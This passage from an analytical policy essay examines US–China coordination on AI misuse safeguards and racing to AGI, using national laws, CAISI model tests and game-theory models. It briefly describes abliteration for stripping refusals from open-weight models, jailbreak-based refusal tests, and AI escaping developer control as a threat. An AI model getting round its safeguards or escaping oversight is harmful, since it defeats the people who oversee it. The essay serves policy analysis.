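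The company seems to have given up little by removing the hacking material. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI programming agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The uncut version's score on the same test would be better evidence, since it would show whether the removal also made the model worse at programming.

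### National rules that do not wait for a rival

Companies chose most of these safeguards themselves, but the incentive argument is about countries. Governments have also adopted rules, and the main ones apply whether or not other countries adopt similar ones.

California's law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if it involves the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish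 a plan for managing these risks and follow it. All developers of covered models must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The law lets each company decide which safeguards are strong enough.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers to file disclosures, publish detailed documents on risk and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

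The US executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals mostly with protecting the targets of attacks. It directs agencies to strengthen the government's own computer systems, set up a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws, and prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It also creates a voluntary arrangement for companies to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to require licenses for new models.

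The European Union's AI Act goes further than the federal order. Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based, must evaluate the models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

China relies more on state checks. Caixin Global describes a system of algorithm filings, mandatory safety assessments, labels on AI-generated content and ethical reviews. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, whose second version appeared in September 2025, warns that extremists and terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it is nonbinding guidance. In October 2026 China also proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting AI tools that find software flaws. AsiaOne reports that the draft cites possible attacks on critical infrastructure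 and core government systems.

These rules show that governments will act against misuse without a promise from other countries. Most of the rules require documents, tests and reports, which are far less burdensome than a long delay, so they don't show how much a government would sacrifice to guard against misuse.

### Pressure from companies and mixed motives

Even modest rules have met resistance. California's governor vetoed a bill in 2024 amid industry opposition, and the state's current law is a pared-back successor (Wilson Sonsini, 2025). New York's governor objected that the original RAISE Act placed broad duties on developers without being specific enough, and the legislature brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the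 RAISE Act* notes that the final version caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

The federal order had a similar history. President Trump was due to sign a stronger draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after the former White House AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* adds that industry representatives had opposed a longer review period because it would slow product releases. The third step of the incentive argument is weaker for government reviews, which take time before a model goes on sale, than for classifiers, which take effect while it is on sale. If a review also delayed work on the next model, *k* would include ground lost to China.

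Motives are often mixed as well. In announcing Project Glasswing, Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. The project included no Chinese institutions, and MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. One of Fable 5's classifiers is meant to stop competitors from copying the model. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to release Fable 5 quickly. It launched the model just over a week after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public (Goldman 2026).

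Moonshot was under pressure too. In July the White House had accused it of using banned Nvidia chips, and the Chinese government proposed its export controls about a week before the new model appeared. It is unclear which of these, if any, influenced the decision.

Mixed motives make it harder to infer from these cases that fear of criminals alone would have been enough, but they do not necessarily make safeguards less likely. A country has two reasons to adopt a restriction that both stops hackers and keeps a rival from copying a model. The danger is that the two aims can require different restrictions. The US order, for example, would have shut out foreign security researchers but not American criminals.

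### Why rational protection can still be too weak

A company deciding on a safeguard counts its own losses, such as lawsuits and lost customers. A country counts the damage to everyone within its borders, so it has reason to demand more than the company would choose. But it doesn't count damage abroad, except where that damage indirectly harms the country. National laws can therefore correct for the domestic damage that companies ignore and still leave damage abroad unaddressed.

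In this example, two identical countries can adopt basic safeguards and then add stricter ones. The numbers are invented, and we assume that each country's savings simply add up.

| | Cost to the country | Damage prevented at home | Damage prevented in the other country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic safeguards | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Stricter addition | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Basic safeguards leave a country better off by 8 whatever the other does, so both countries adopt them, as in a harmony game. The stricter addition costs 6 and prevents only 4 in damage at home, so a country that adopts it alone loses 2 while the other gains 4. If both adopt it, each avoids 8 in damage, for a net gain of 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country would like the other to adopt the addition but has no reason to adopt it itself.

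The same threat can therefore produce either game, depending on how strict the safeguard is. The problem grows as the harm spreads over more countries. If a model's misuse would do equal damage in ten countries, the host country has reason to pay for a safeguard only up to a tenth of the total damage the safeguard would prevent. For a pathogen that could spread worldwide, a government might spend what it considers a lot and still spend much less than the danger to everyone would justify.

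## Where national safeguards against misuse depend on other countries

The case for a country safeguarding its models on its own is weakest when attackers can easily switch to another country's model. Chan calls this switching "safety arbitrage", and it can leave a country paying for safeguards that prevent almost no damage.

Zheng Lefeng, another contributor to the Brookings collection, writes about "security arbitrage" and worries that attackers could still go elsewhere even if the United States and China reached a deal.

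### When the laxer country sets the level

Suppose two countries each choose a level of safeguards from 0 (none) to 3 (strict). Each level costs a country 1. Attackers always use the laxer country's models, so both countries are only as safe as the lower of the two levels, and each level of that shared protection is worth 2 to each of them. A country that chooses level *a* while the other chooses *b* therefore receives

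2 × min(*a*, *b*) − *a*.

Economists call this a weakest-link game. The table gives one country's payoffs, with its best reply to each choice by the other in bold.

| Its own level | Other at 0 | Other at 1 | Other at 2 | Other at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | **1** | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | **2** | 2 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 | 1 | **3** |

Misuse is now a stag hunt instead of a harmony game. Each country's best reply is always to match the other, so every matched pair is an equilibrium. Both do best at (3, 3), but if both are at 0, a country that moves to 3 alone lowers its own payoff by 3 and makes nobody safer.

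If the other country will choose 3 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, level *a* earns *a*(2*p* − 1) on average. A country should therefore choose 3 if it is more than 50% confident that the other will, and 0 if it is less confident. Hedging with a middle level never does better. Reaching 3 is much harder with more countries. If ten countries choose independently, each needs to think that every one of the other nine is about 93% likely to choose 3. Higher stakes lower the confidence needed. If each level of shared protection were worth 10 instead of 2, two countries would need only 10% confidence in each other. This is some reason to expect more progress on biological weapons, where the stakes are higher, than on fraud.

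Neither country gains by cheating in this game. A country that lowers its safeguards from 3 to 1 while the other stays at 3 saves 2 in costs but loses 4 in protection. The earlier example of stricter safeguards was different because each country's safeguards prevented a fixed amount of damage, and each country preferred to leave the expense to the other.

Not all real attackers would switch, because some stay with the model they know and some find the laxer one too weak. Let *s* be the share of the damage that comes from attackers who would switch. Going one level above the other country then costs 1 and is worth 2(1 − *s*), so it is worthwhile whenever *s* is below one half. In that case strict safeguards are again the best choice whatever the other country does. Whether *s* is that low depends heavily on how good a substitute the laxer model is.

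### Open-weight models

Someone who downloads an open-weight model bypasses the developer's classifiers, and the developer cannot ban them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that such models largely lack this outer layer of protection, which leaves only their training to refuse harmful requests.

Users can remove that training too. One method, abliteration, alters the weights to suppress the internal activity that produces refusals. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust.

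Once a model's weights are published, no one can recall the copies. In June the US government could force Anthropic to cut off foreign users because Anthropic controlled access to its models. Such an order would not work on weights that people have already saved on their own machines. In the weakest-link game, publishing the weights permanently sets the safeguard level for that model close to 0 in every country. A government that later regrets allowing publication can only be stricter about future models.

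American companies also publish weights, and *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found OpenAI's open-weight model substantially less safe than the closed models it tested.

*s* stays below 1 because attackers who switch to an open model usually give up some ability. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured how much for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. The British and American institutes had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest US models reached 28.5. In a separate test on 41 software flaws, the leading models ran code of their own choosing on the target, the most serious result possible, for 20 flaws on average. Kimi K3 never did so.

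Those averages may understate the danger. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, is much better at hacking, even after Moonshot's cuts to its training. Closed models have improved too, so the July gap is only a rough guide to the present one. Guarding the best closed models probably still keeps their newest abilities from criminals for some months, which gives defenders time to repair software. But it does little about abilities that open models already have.

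### How reliably Chinese and American models refuse

CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking, both as written and when CAISI repeated them with the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. CAISI then gave it ten tasks that required building an attack from a known software flaw, without stating any bad intent, and the model never refused in up to 300 turns. It also complied with sensitive biology questions more often than the American models and gave more detail.

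The second result matters more for security than the first because a criminal does not have to state a criminal purpose. The biology result is harder to interpret because CAISI scored the answers for compliance and detail but not for correctness, so some may have been useless.

CAISI also tested the models under different conditions. It reached the American models through their developers' services, with classifiers switched on, but downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. Z.ai may filter requests on its own service, which CAISI did not test. The comparison is right for judging what an attacker can obtain, because an attacker can also download GLM-5.2, but it is a poor measure of how much care Chinese and American developers take. CAISI is also an agency of a government that competes with China, which is a reason to want similar tests from others.

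Chinese developers may be improving their safeguards. In 2025 CAISI found that the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. GLM-5.2 seems to have done far better on this kind of request, but the tests differed, so the figures don't show how much of the gap has closed.

Better refusals would mainly stop people who can only type prompts, a large group that includes the untrained would-be poisoner Chan worries about. A country that wants to stop someone with the hardware and skill to strip the safeguards from a downloaded model has to rely on the model never having learned the dangerous information, or on the model not being published.

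### Could the United States and China agree on a minimum?

In the Brookings collection, Chan proposes three steps the two governments could take together. Common guidelines would restrict what models in both countries tell users about hacking, chemistry and biology. The governments would share information on people who try to misuse models, including examples of their prompts. An emergency channel would help them work out who was behind an attack, because a terrorist group might make its attack look like the other government's work.

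The other contributors support these steps but disagree about how much they would achieve. Michael O'Hanlon questions whether they would be enough. Laboratories and computers are harder to monitor than nuclear plants, which are large and distinctive, and governments have never agreed on how to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. He sees promise in screening customers who order synthetic DNA. But he expects such efforts to work only if the major powers act with shared purpose instead of using the technology against each other, and he ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a settlement.

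Qi is more hopeful about cooperation, provided it meets three conditions. It should address specific dangers, such as attacks on hospitals or help with designing pathogens, and leave political values aside. It should begin with small steps, such as parallel guardrails on chemical and biological outputs, so that each side gains confidence from what the other does. And it should not hold back economic development. The last condition could cause trouble later, because Qi opposes broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities, and restricting the publication of model weights might count as such a limit.

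Zheng agrees that the two countries can cooperate on this while competing on everything else. Both fear the same attackers, and keeping dangerous abilities from third parties does not require either to slow its own AI development. But he doubts that an agreement between only the two would be broad enough. Controls on nuclear material worked partly because the material was scarce and hard to make, whereas companies and researchers in many countries already have capable models. He therefore wants a bilateral understanding to be the start of a wider one through the United Nations.

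O'Hanlon's worry fits into the weakest-link example if each government counts a fraction *w* of its rival's gains as its own loss. Raising its safeguards one level toward the rival's brings a country a net 1 but also brings the rival 2, so the move is worth only 1 − 2*w*. Once *w* is above one half, each country does best with no safeguards, whatever the other does. But if *w* is below 1, both still prefer (3, 3) to (0, 0). Strong enough rivalry thus turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Zheng in effect argues that *w* is small for terrorism and crime. That seems plausible for a pandemic, which could reach both countries, and less so for hackers who mostly attack the rival.

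### Governments that cannot act and governments that will not

A third country can undo an agreement between the United States and China for two different reasons. Its government may lack the investigators, laws and technical staff to stop attackers, as Qi says of many developing countries. Or it may be able to stop them but prefer not to, perhaps because they bring in money or harm its enemies.

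Money can solve a lack of capacity. Suppose a third country joins the weakest-link game but has so few trained people that each level costs it 3. A level is worth only 2 to it, so it stays at 0, and the other two have no reason to do more. If they pay it slightly over 1 per level, all three can reach level 3. If the two donors split the aid equally, each pays a little over 1.5 and is left with a gain of almost 1.5 instead of nothing. A donor paying alone would spend its entire gain, so the two have to agree on how to split the cost.

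Aid of this kind doesn't help with a government that shelters attackers, because that government could already stop them if it wanted to. Paying it to act might even reward it for having waited. Easier police cooperation doesn't help much either. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends standard procedures for sharing information, investigating jointly and collecting evidence across borders, with the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime as its model. Such procedures would speed up cases between willing governments, but a government that protects criminals can decline to join a treaty, or join and then answer requests slowly.

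### Resolution 1540

The United Nations has tried to make every country police non-state actors on its territory. In April 2004 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which concerns nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. According to the Stimson Center (2024), governments were reacting to the terrorist attacks of 2001 and the exposure of A. Q. Khan's nuclear proliferation. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it impose duties on all members, including those that would never have signed a treaty.

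UNODA's *1540 Committee* (2008), a collection from the UN's disarmament office, reprints the text. It has three main obligations:

- No country may support non-state actors that try to develop, acquire or use these weapons.
- Every country must adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire or use them, or to help others do so.
- Every country must control the weapons and related materials, through secure storage, border checks and export rules.

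The resolution also invites capable countries to assist those that lack the laws, experience or resources. It therefore addresses both kinds of failure by prohibiting support for attackers and encouraging aid to governments that struggle to stop them.

Nearly every country has submitted at least one report. The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025) put the number at 185, with eight still missing 21 years after the resolution asked for first reports within six months. Implementation is much further behind. A 2022 review put it at 56% worldwide, about 6% higher than in 2016, and at that pace full implementation would come no earlier than the 2060s. The Stimson Center points out that this figure only counts how many fields in a standard form contain an entry, so it does not measure whether the laws work.

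Aid has also been slow. Although 46 countries and 20 international organizations have offered it, the 1540 Committee received only five new requests for aid in 2025. The Stimson Center found that countries have trouble getting technical help through the committee, so the low number probably doesn't mean that few countries need help.

Rivalry among the major powers has also weakened the committee. In March 2026 it still had no chair, and only six of its nine expert posts were filled, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). The United States wanted the experts to work with less supervision, while Russia wanted the committee to direct them strictly. The British diplomat MacNaughtan, in *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, complained that unwarranted objections kept the experts away from outreach events. An earlier UN press release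 reported calls to end a "political deadlock" over the committee's work program and vacant posts.

The resolution may have led dozens of countries to pass laws they would otherwise have lacked, and nobody knows how many attacks those laws prevented, so none of this shows that it failed. But it relies heavily on governments to report on themselves and sets no specific penalty for a breach. It shows that a universal legal duty can get countries to file reports and pass some laws, but gives much less reason to think that such a duty would change the behavior of a government determined to shelter attackers.

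Part of Resolution 1540 might already apply to AI. The resolution defines "related materials" to include technology on national control lists that could be used to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. On a literal reading, a country that put certain biological design models on its list would then have to control them under the resolution. The resolution does not cover hacking, and the Stimson Center sees little chance of expanding it while the major powers are so divided.

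### Which problems need an enforceable duty

*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for governments to act together: harm that crosses borders, regulatory arbitrage, uneven capacity to govern, and interoperability, meaning that different countries' rules and technical systems work together. It applies these to nine policy areas and finds strong benefits from international action in five, including model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management. The benefits are lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias reduction.

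That ranking shows where countries should act together but not whether they need a treaty to do it. For misuse, that depends on whether a country would gain by dropping its safeguards while the others kept theirs.

| Problem | Main factor | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers pick the laxest model that a company hosts | Regulatory arbitrage | Shared minimum standards |
| Countries record and test for misuse in incompatible ways | Interoperability | Common formats and information exchange |
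| A government lacks the means to stop attackers | Uneven capacity | Aid |
| A government shelters attackers | Cross-border harm | Enforceable duties |
| A company publishes weights with very dangerous abilities | Cross-border harm | Enforceable duties |

Minimum standards for hosted models can probably work without penalties, unless rivalry is so intense that each country welcomes the other's losses. Neither side gains by going below the standard, but each has to believe that the other is keeping to it. The United States can check Chinese open-weight models directly, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. China has less opportunity to examine closed American models, so it would need published test results or some form of access.

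Companies can practice arbitrage too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes firms that relocate to escape strict rules, and a government might relax its own rules to attract them. *AI regulation* models this as a sequence in which a government regulates, companies comply or evade, and the government then either tolerates the evasion or extends its rules across borders. The EU's AI Act already extends its rules this way by covering companies wherever they are based. Developers therefore gain less by moving, but the Act doesn't affect an attacker who has downloaded the weights.

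Exchanging information also usually benefits both countries. A list of known criminals' methods helps whoever receives it. Details of an unrepaired software flaw are riskier to share because the other government could use them for its own attacks. Exchanges would probably have to leave those details out until a fix exists.

The International AI Safety Report lists several drawbacks of coordination, including long negotiations, less national control and fewer chances to try out different rules. These are good reasons to limit formal duties to cases where a country or its companies profit from harm to others. Formal duties should also cover the strictest precautions against engineered pathogens, since these may mostly protect people abroad.

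Publishing weights may be the hardest of these cases between the United States and China. A developer gains users and influence from an open model, while people everywhere bear the risk. If each government values that influence enough to want its own companies to publish while the other country's hold back, the two face a prisoner's dilemma. Breaches of an agreement would be easy to see because publication is public. But penalties would not bring the weights back, so an agreement would have to require testing before release. To meet Qi's objection to broad limits, it would also have to restrict only models that tests show to be exceptionally dangerous.

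## Racing and loss of control as a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt

Most precautions against loss of control take time, unlike safeguards on a released model. Developers have to test each system before they build the next one, and stop if the results are bad. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a test for dangerous abilities is of little use to a developer that cannot risk stopping. Speed also reduces what researchers can learn. If racing doubles the pace of development, they have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it.

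Whoever builds a decisive system first keeps most of the advantage, but a system that nobody can control endangers every country. A government deciding whether to race therefore counts all of its own gain but only its own share of the damage. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a similar problem with companies, which profit from deploying AI that nobody has properly checked while the rest of society shares the risk.

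This rules out a harmony game but leaves open whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. The answer matters because trust between the two governments could stop the race only if it is a stag hunt.

### The RAND model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reduce the question to a single inequality. They work at RAND, an American research organization, and define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Two countries each choose once between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them then builds AGI first. The payoffs depend on four quantities (A and B are now payoffs instead of countries):

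- **A** is the value of being first.
- **B** is the value of being second, which is above zero because the second country can still adopt the technology.
- **x** is the chance that a country at the baseline pace finishes first against one that accelerates. It is below one half.
- **c** is the cost that both countries bear if at least one of them accelerates. It covers loss of control, misuse and war between great powers.

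If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. With A at 100, B at 20 and x at 0.3, one country's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps to baseline | 60 | 44 − c |
| It accelerates | 76 − c | 60 − c |

The 76, for example, is a 70% chance of 100 plus a 30% chance of 20. Against a rival at the baseline pace, accelerating is better if 76 − c is more than 60, so the dividing line is c = 16. In general, racing is the dominant choice when

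(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is a country's gain from accelerating, which is the increase in its chance of winning times the difference in value between first and second place.

If c is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because both countries accelerate and get 50 each, although both would get 60 by holding back. If c is 30, a country whose rival holds back gets 60 by doing the same and 46 by accelerating, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. Mutual acceleration is also an equilibrium, because a country whose rival accelerates gets 30 by doing the same and 14 by holding back. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and it has the structure of a stag hunt.

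The formulas also show how much trust the stag hunt requires. Accelerating gains a country 16 whatever its rival does, but it causes the cost c only if the rival holds back. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worthwhile when *p* × c is at least 16. A country needs to be 80% confident that its rival will hold back when c is 20, 53% when c is 30, and only 10% when c is 160.

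In this model, both countries see the same risks and rewards, an assumption that Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation. Suppose instead that one government puts c at 10 and the other at 30. The first, which sees little danger, will accelerate whatever the other does. The second, if it knows this, will accelerate too, even though both would rather avoid a race.

They may also disagree about how much it matters to come first. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that the United States focuses more on building the most advanced models and China more on spreading AI through its economy. If a country valued second place at 60 because it could adopt the technology quickly, its dividing line would fall from 16 to 8.

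### Does one racer do all the damage?

If the rival races, restraint is never the better choice in this model, however large c is. At c = 1,000, a country would get −940 by joining the race and −956 by staying out. The rival's racing already imposes all of c, so the country may as well improve its chance of finishing first. Abraham and colleagues find an exception only if caution makes a country *more* likely to finish first, which they consider unrealistic.

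In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, a country pauses alone if losing control would be bad enough. The models differ mainly in what happens when the careful country wins. Abraham and colleagues still subtract c from its payoff because its rival was reckless, while in Roussel and colleagues' model only the winner's precautions matter. With that change, a country in the RAND example would get 44 − 0.7c by holding back alone and 60 − c by joining the race, so it would hold back alone if c were above about 53. It would match a restrained rival if c were above about 23. All three games would then be possible, depending on c.

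A second racer might also add to the danger, another possibility that Abraham and colleagues leave for later work. Joining the race is worth 16, so a country would do better to stay out if joining raised its expected damage by more than that. If each racing program has an independent 15% chance of causing a disaster, two programs together carry a risk of about 28%, almost 13 percentage points more than one. A country would then stay out if a disaster would do it more than about 125 in damage, a little more than the whole value of victory in this example.

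But the two programs' chances of losing control are probably not independent. Developers in both countries use similar methods, so a flaw that let one system escape control could well be present in the other. In that case the second program would add much less to the overall risk.

The RAND assumption therefore seems too strong as a general rule. It is closer to the truth in the situation governments probably fear most, where the rival is likely to finish first with an unsafe system that nobody else could contain. A government in that position has little to gain from being careful on its own.

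### The case for a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They accept two assumptions that advocates of racing make and try to show that these undermine the case for racing. The first is that superintelligence would give the country that built it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments are rational, understand what is at stake and care above all about survival.

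A country that raced under these conditions would face three dangers in turn:

1. **War.** A system that could defeat a nuclear power would threaten every rival's survival. If rivals could steal the research, they would keep up. If they couldn't, they would have reason to attack the data centers before the project was complete.
2. **Loss of control.** A system stronger than the armies of the great powers would be extremely dangerous if it escaped. A decisive lead also probably requires very rapid improvement, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system.
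3. **Concentrated power.** Whoever controlled the system could dominate their own country too. An American victory might therefore end the democracy that it was supposed to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that each government would rather not build superintelligence if it believed its rival would not. They assign a payoff of 10 to mutual restraint, 2 to racing alone, 1 to mutual racing and 0 to holding back alone. With these payoffs, a country does better by holding back if it is more than about 11% confident that its rival will too, which fits their claim that an agreement could work with imperfect verification. But the numbers are illustrative, and the threshold is low because the gap between 10 and 2 is large.

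The assumption about survival matters more than it may seem. Let defeat and catastrophe both be worth 0, victory 1 and the present balance of power *v*. Suppose a country that races against a restrained rival causes a catastrophe with probability *q* and otherwise wins. It does better to hold back if *v* > 1 − *q*. A government that wants only to survive values the present balance as much as victory, so *v* is 1 and any risk of catastrophe is a reason to hold back. If the government also wants to dominate and puts *v* at 0.7, it holds back only if the risk is above 30%.

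The argument is thus strongest for governments that want security. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments want this but don't argue that real ones do. They also assume that mutual restraint preserves the present balance. In the RAND model and the model by Roussel and colleagues, restraint only slows the race, and one country still eventually wins. A government that expected this would find restraint less attractive.

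Even rational governments that want only to survive may race out of fear. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will choose the 10% risk. The example is consistent with a stag hunt, but it shows how moderate suspicion can lead a government to race even when it strongly prefers restraint.

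### Would the winner really dominate?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the first assumption. A very advanced system might defeat a country that has only today's AI, but not one whose systems are only slightly behind. To dominate, a country might need a long lead, which would be hard to keep. Rivals can steal the leader's models, train their own on those models' answers, or sabotage its data centers. An "intelligence explosion," in which AI rapidly improves AI, might create a long lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control.

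Doubt about decisive advantage reduces the reward for racing, but it also weakens the case for restraint by making war less likely and an escaped system less dangerous. Both sides of the RAND inequality become smaller, so the game could shift toward either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum nevertheless think that the full set of arguments turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. They start with the payoffs that an advocate of racing might accept and change one of them at a time:

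| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Add the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | **1** | 0 |
| Doubt decisive advantage | 3 | **3** | 1 | 0 |
| Add cooperation and deterrence | **5** | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first change, from 2 to 1, reflects dangers such as loss of control and nuclear instability. For example, AI might locate a rival's hidden missile submarines and so weaken the rival's ability to retaliate. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma after this change, but a worse one. The second change produces a tie, so racing is no longer better than restraint against a restrained rival, though it is still never worse. Only the last change turns the game into a stag hunt.

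That last step is open to challenge. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of mutual restraint to 5 because cooperation and deterrence can reduce the risks. But some of that cooperation would itself require an agreement, so the final row partly describes the game after governments have started to cooperate. It would be better to reach the same result by lowering the payoff for racing alone, since a lone racer can also lose control of its system and they subtract nothing for this. Any payoff below 3 for racing alone would give a stag hunt without counting the benefits of cooperation.

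They take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race. They think no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race too. This argument depends on the countries having time to respond to each other, because in a game where both choose once and at the same time, neither choice can influence the other.

### Enmity and information

The models so far offer two choices, but real developers can take more or fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each of several teams choose any level of safety *s* from 0 to 1. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its system causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A successful system is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* is **enmity**,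 so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If two teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, each has an even chance of winning. A small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(2*e*), and the teams take full precautions if μ/(2*e*) is 1 or more.

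With μ at 1.5, the formulas for two teams give these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | High enmity (*e* = 1) | Lower enmity (*e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 25% | 0% |
| Only their own skill | 50% | 33% |
| Everyone's skill | 52% | 30% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer. More surprisingly, the risk is lowest when the teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take chances, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its own precautions to stay in front. When enmity is lower, though, knowing everyone's skill is slightly safer than knowing only one's own, because a leader that sees it is well ahead can be careful.

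This result depends partly on the rule that the team with the best score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) adds an element of chance and finds that races are usually more dangerous when small leads are more decisive. Two countries that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners on safety. The second effect is stronger only when small leads decide the race. Otherwise, openness about capabilities makes the race safer than secrecy does.

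The information in these models is about *capability*, so they do not imply that the United States and China should avoid monitoring each other. A country in a stag hunt needs to know whether its rival is exercising *restraint*. If the rival is holding back, knowing this can only help. But an inspection may reveal both capability and restraint, and a country that learns its rival is cautious but only a month behind might feel more pressure than before.

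Hostility also affects how a country behaves when it is behind. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. This result is more encouraging than that of Roussel and colleagues' model, in which the follower often races.

### When sabotage is an option

A country that fears losing the race can also attack its rival's project. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models this possibility for the United States and China. In a single round, mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. The situation becomes less stable when Root adds "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might provide, repeated rounds and the option of striking first. Root then adds dangers that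 accumulate over time, including misuse and misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend), and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

The threat of sabotage might have a better effect than sabotage itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any country that made an aggressive bid for dominance would expect its rivals to disable the project. In the RAND model, the threat would reduce what a country gains by accelerating. If the expected sabotage cut a lone racer's chance of winning from 70% to 60%, the dividing line would fall from 16 to 8, not counting any damage from the attack.

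For this to work, each government has to believe that the other would notice a dangerous project in time and be willing to attack it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that better computer security could make covert sabotage fail, leaving missile strikes as the only credible threat. They also expect the deterrent to weaken as more efficient methods let developers do without huge data centers. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. I find the risk of escalation a strong reason to prefer his approach, though mutual restraint would still need some way to deal with a country that cheated.

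### The assumptions that change the game

Much of the disagreement among these models comes from what they assume about the prize and the danger.

| Model | Assumption that leads to racing or sabotage | Change that favors restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | The gain from accelerating exceeds the shared cost | The shared cost exceeds the gain |
| Katzke and Futerman | Governments want dominance enough to accept the risk | Governments mainly want to survive |
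| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | The first country to build AGI can dominate the rest | A lead brings less power, and cooperation brings benefits |
| Root | Shared catastrophic risks play no part | Shared risks accumulate |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Enmity is high and cutting corners helps a lot | Enmity is lower or skill matters more |
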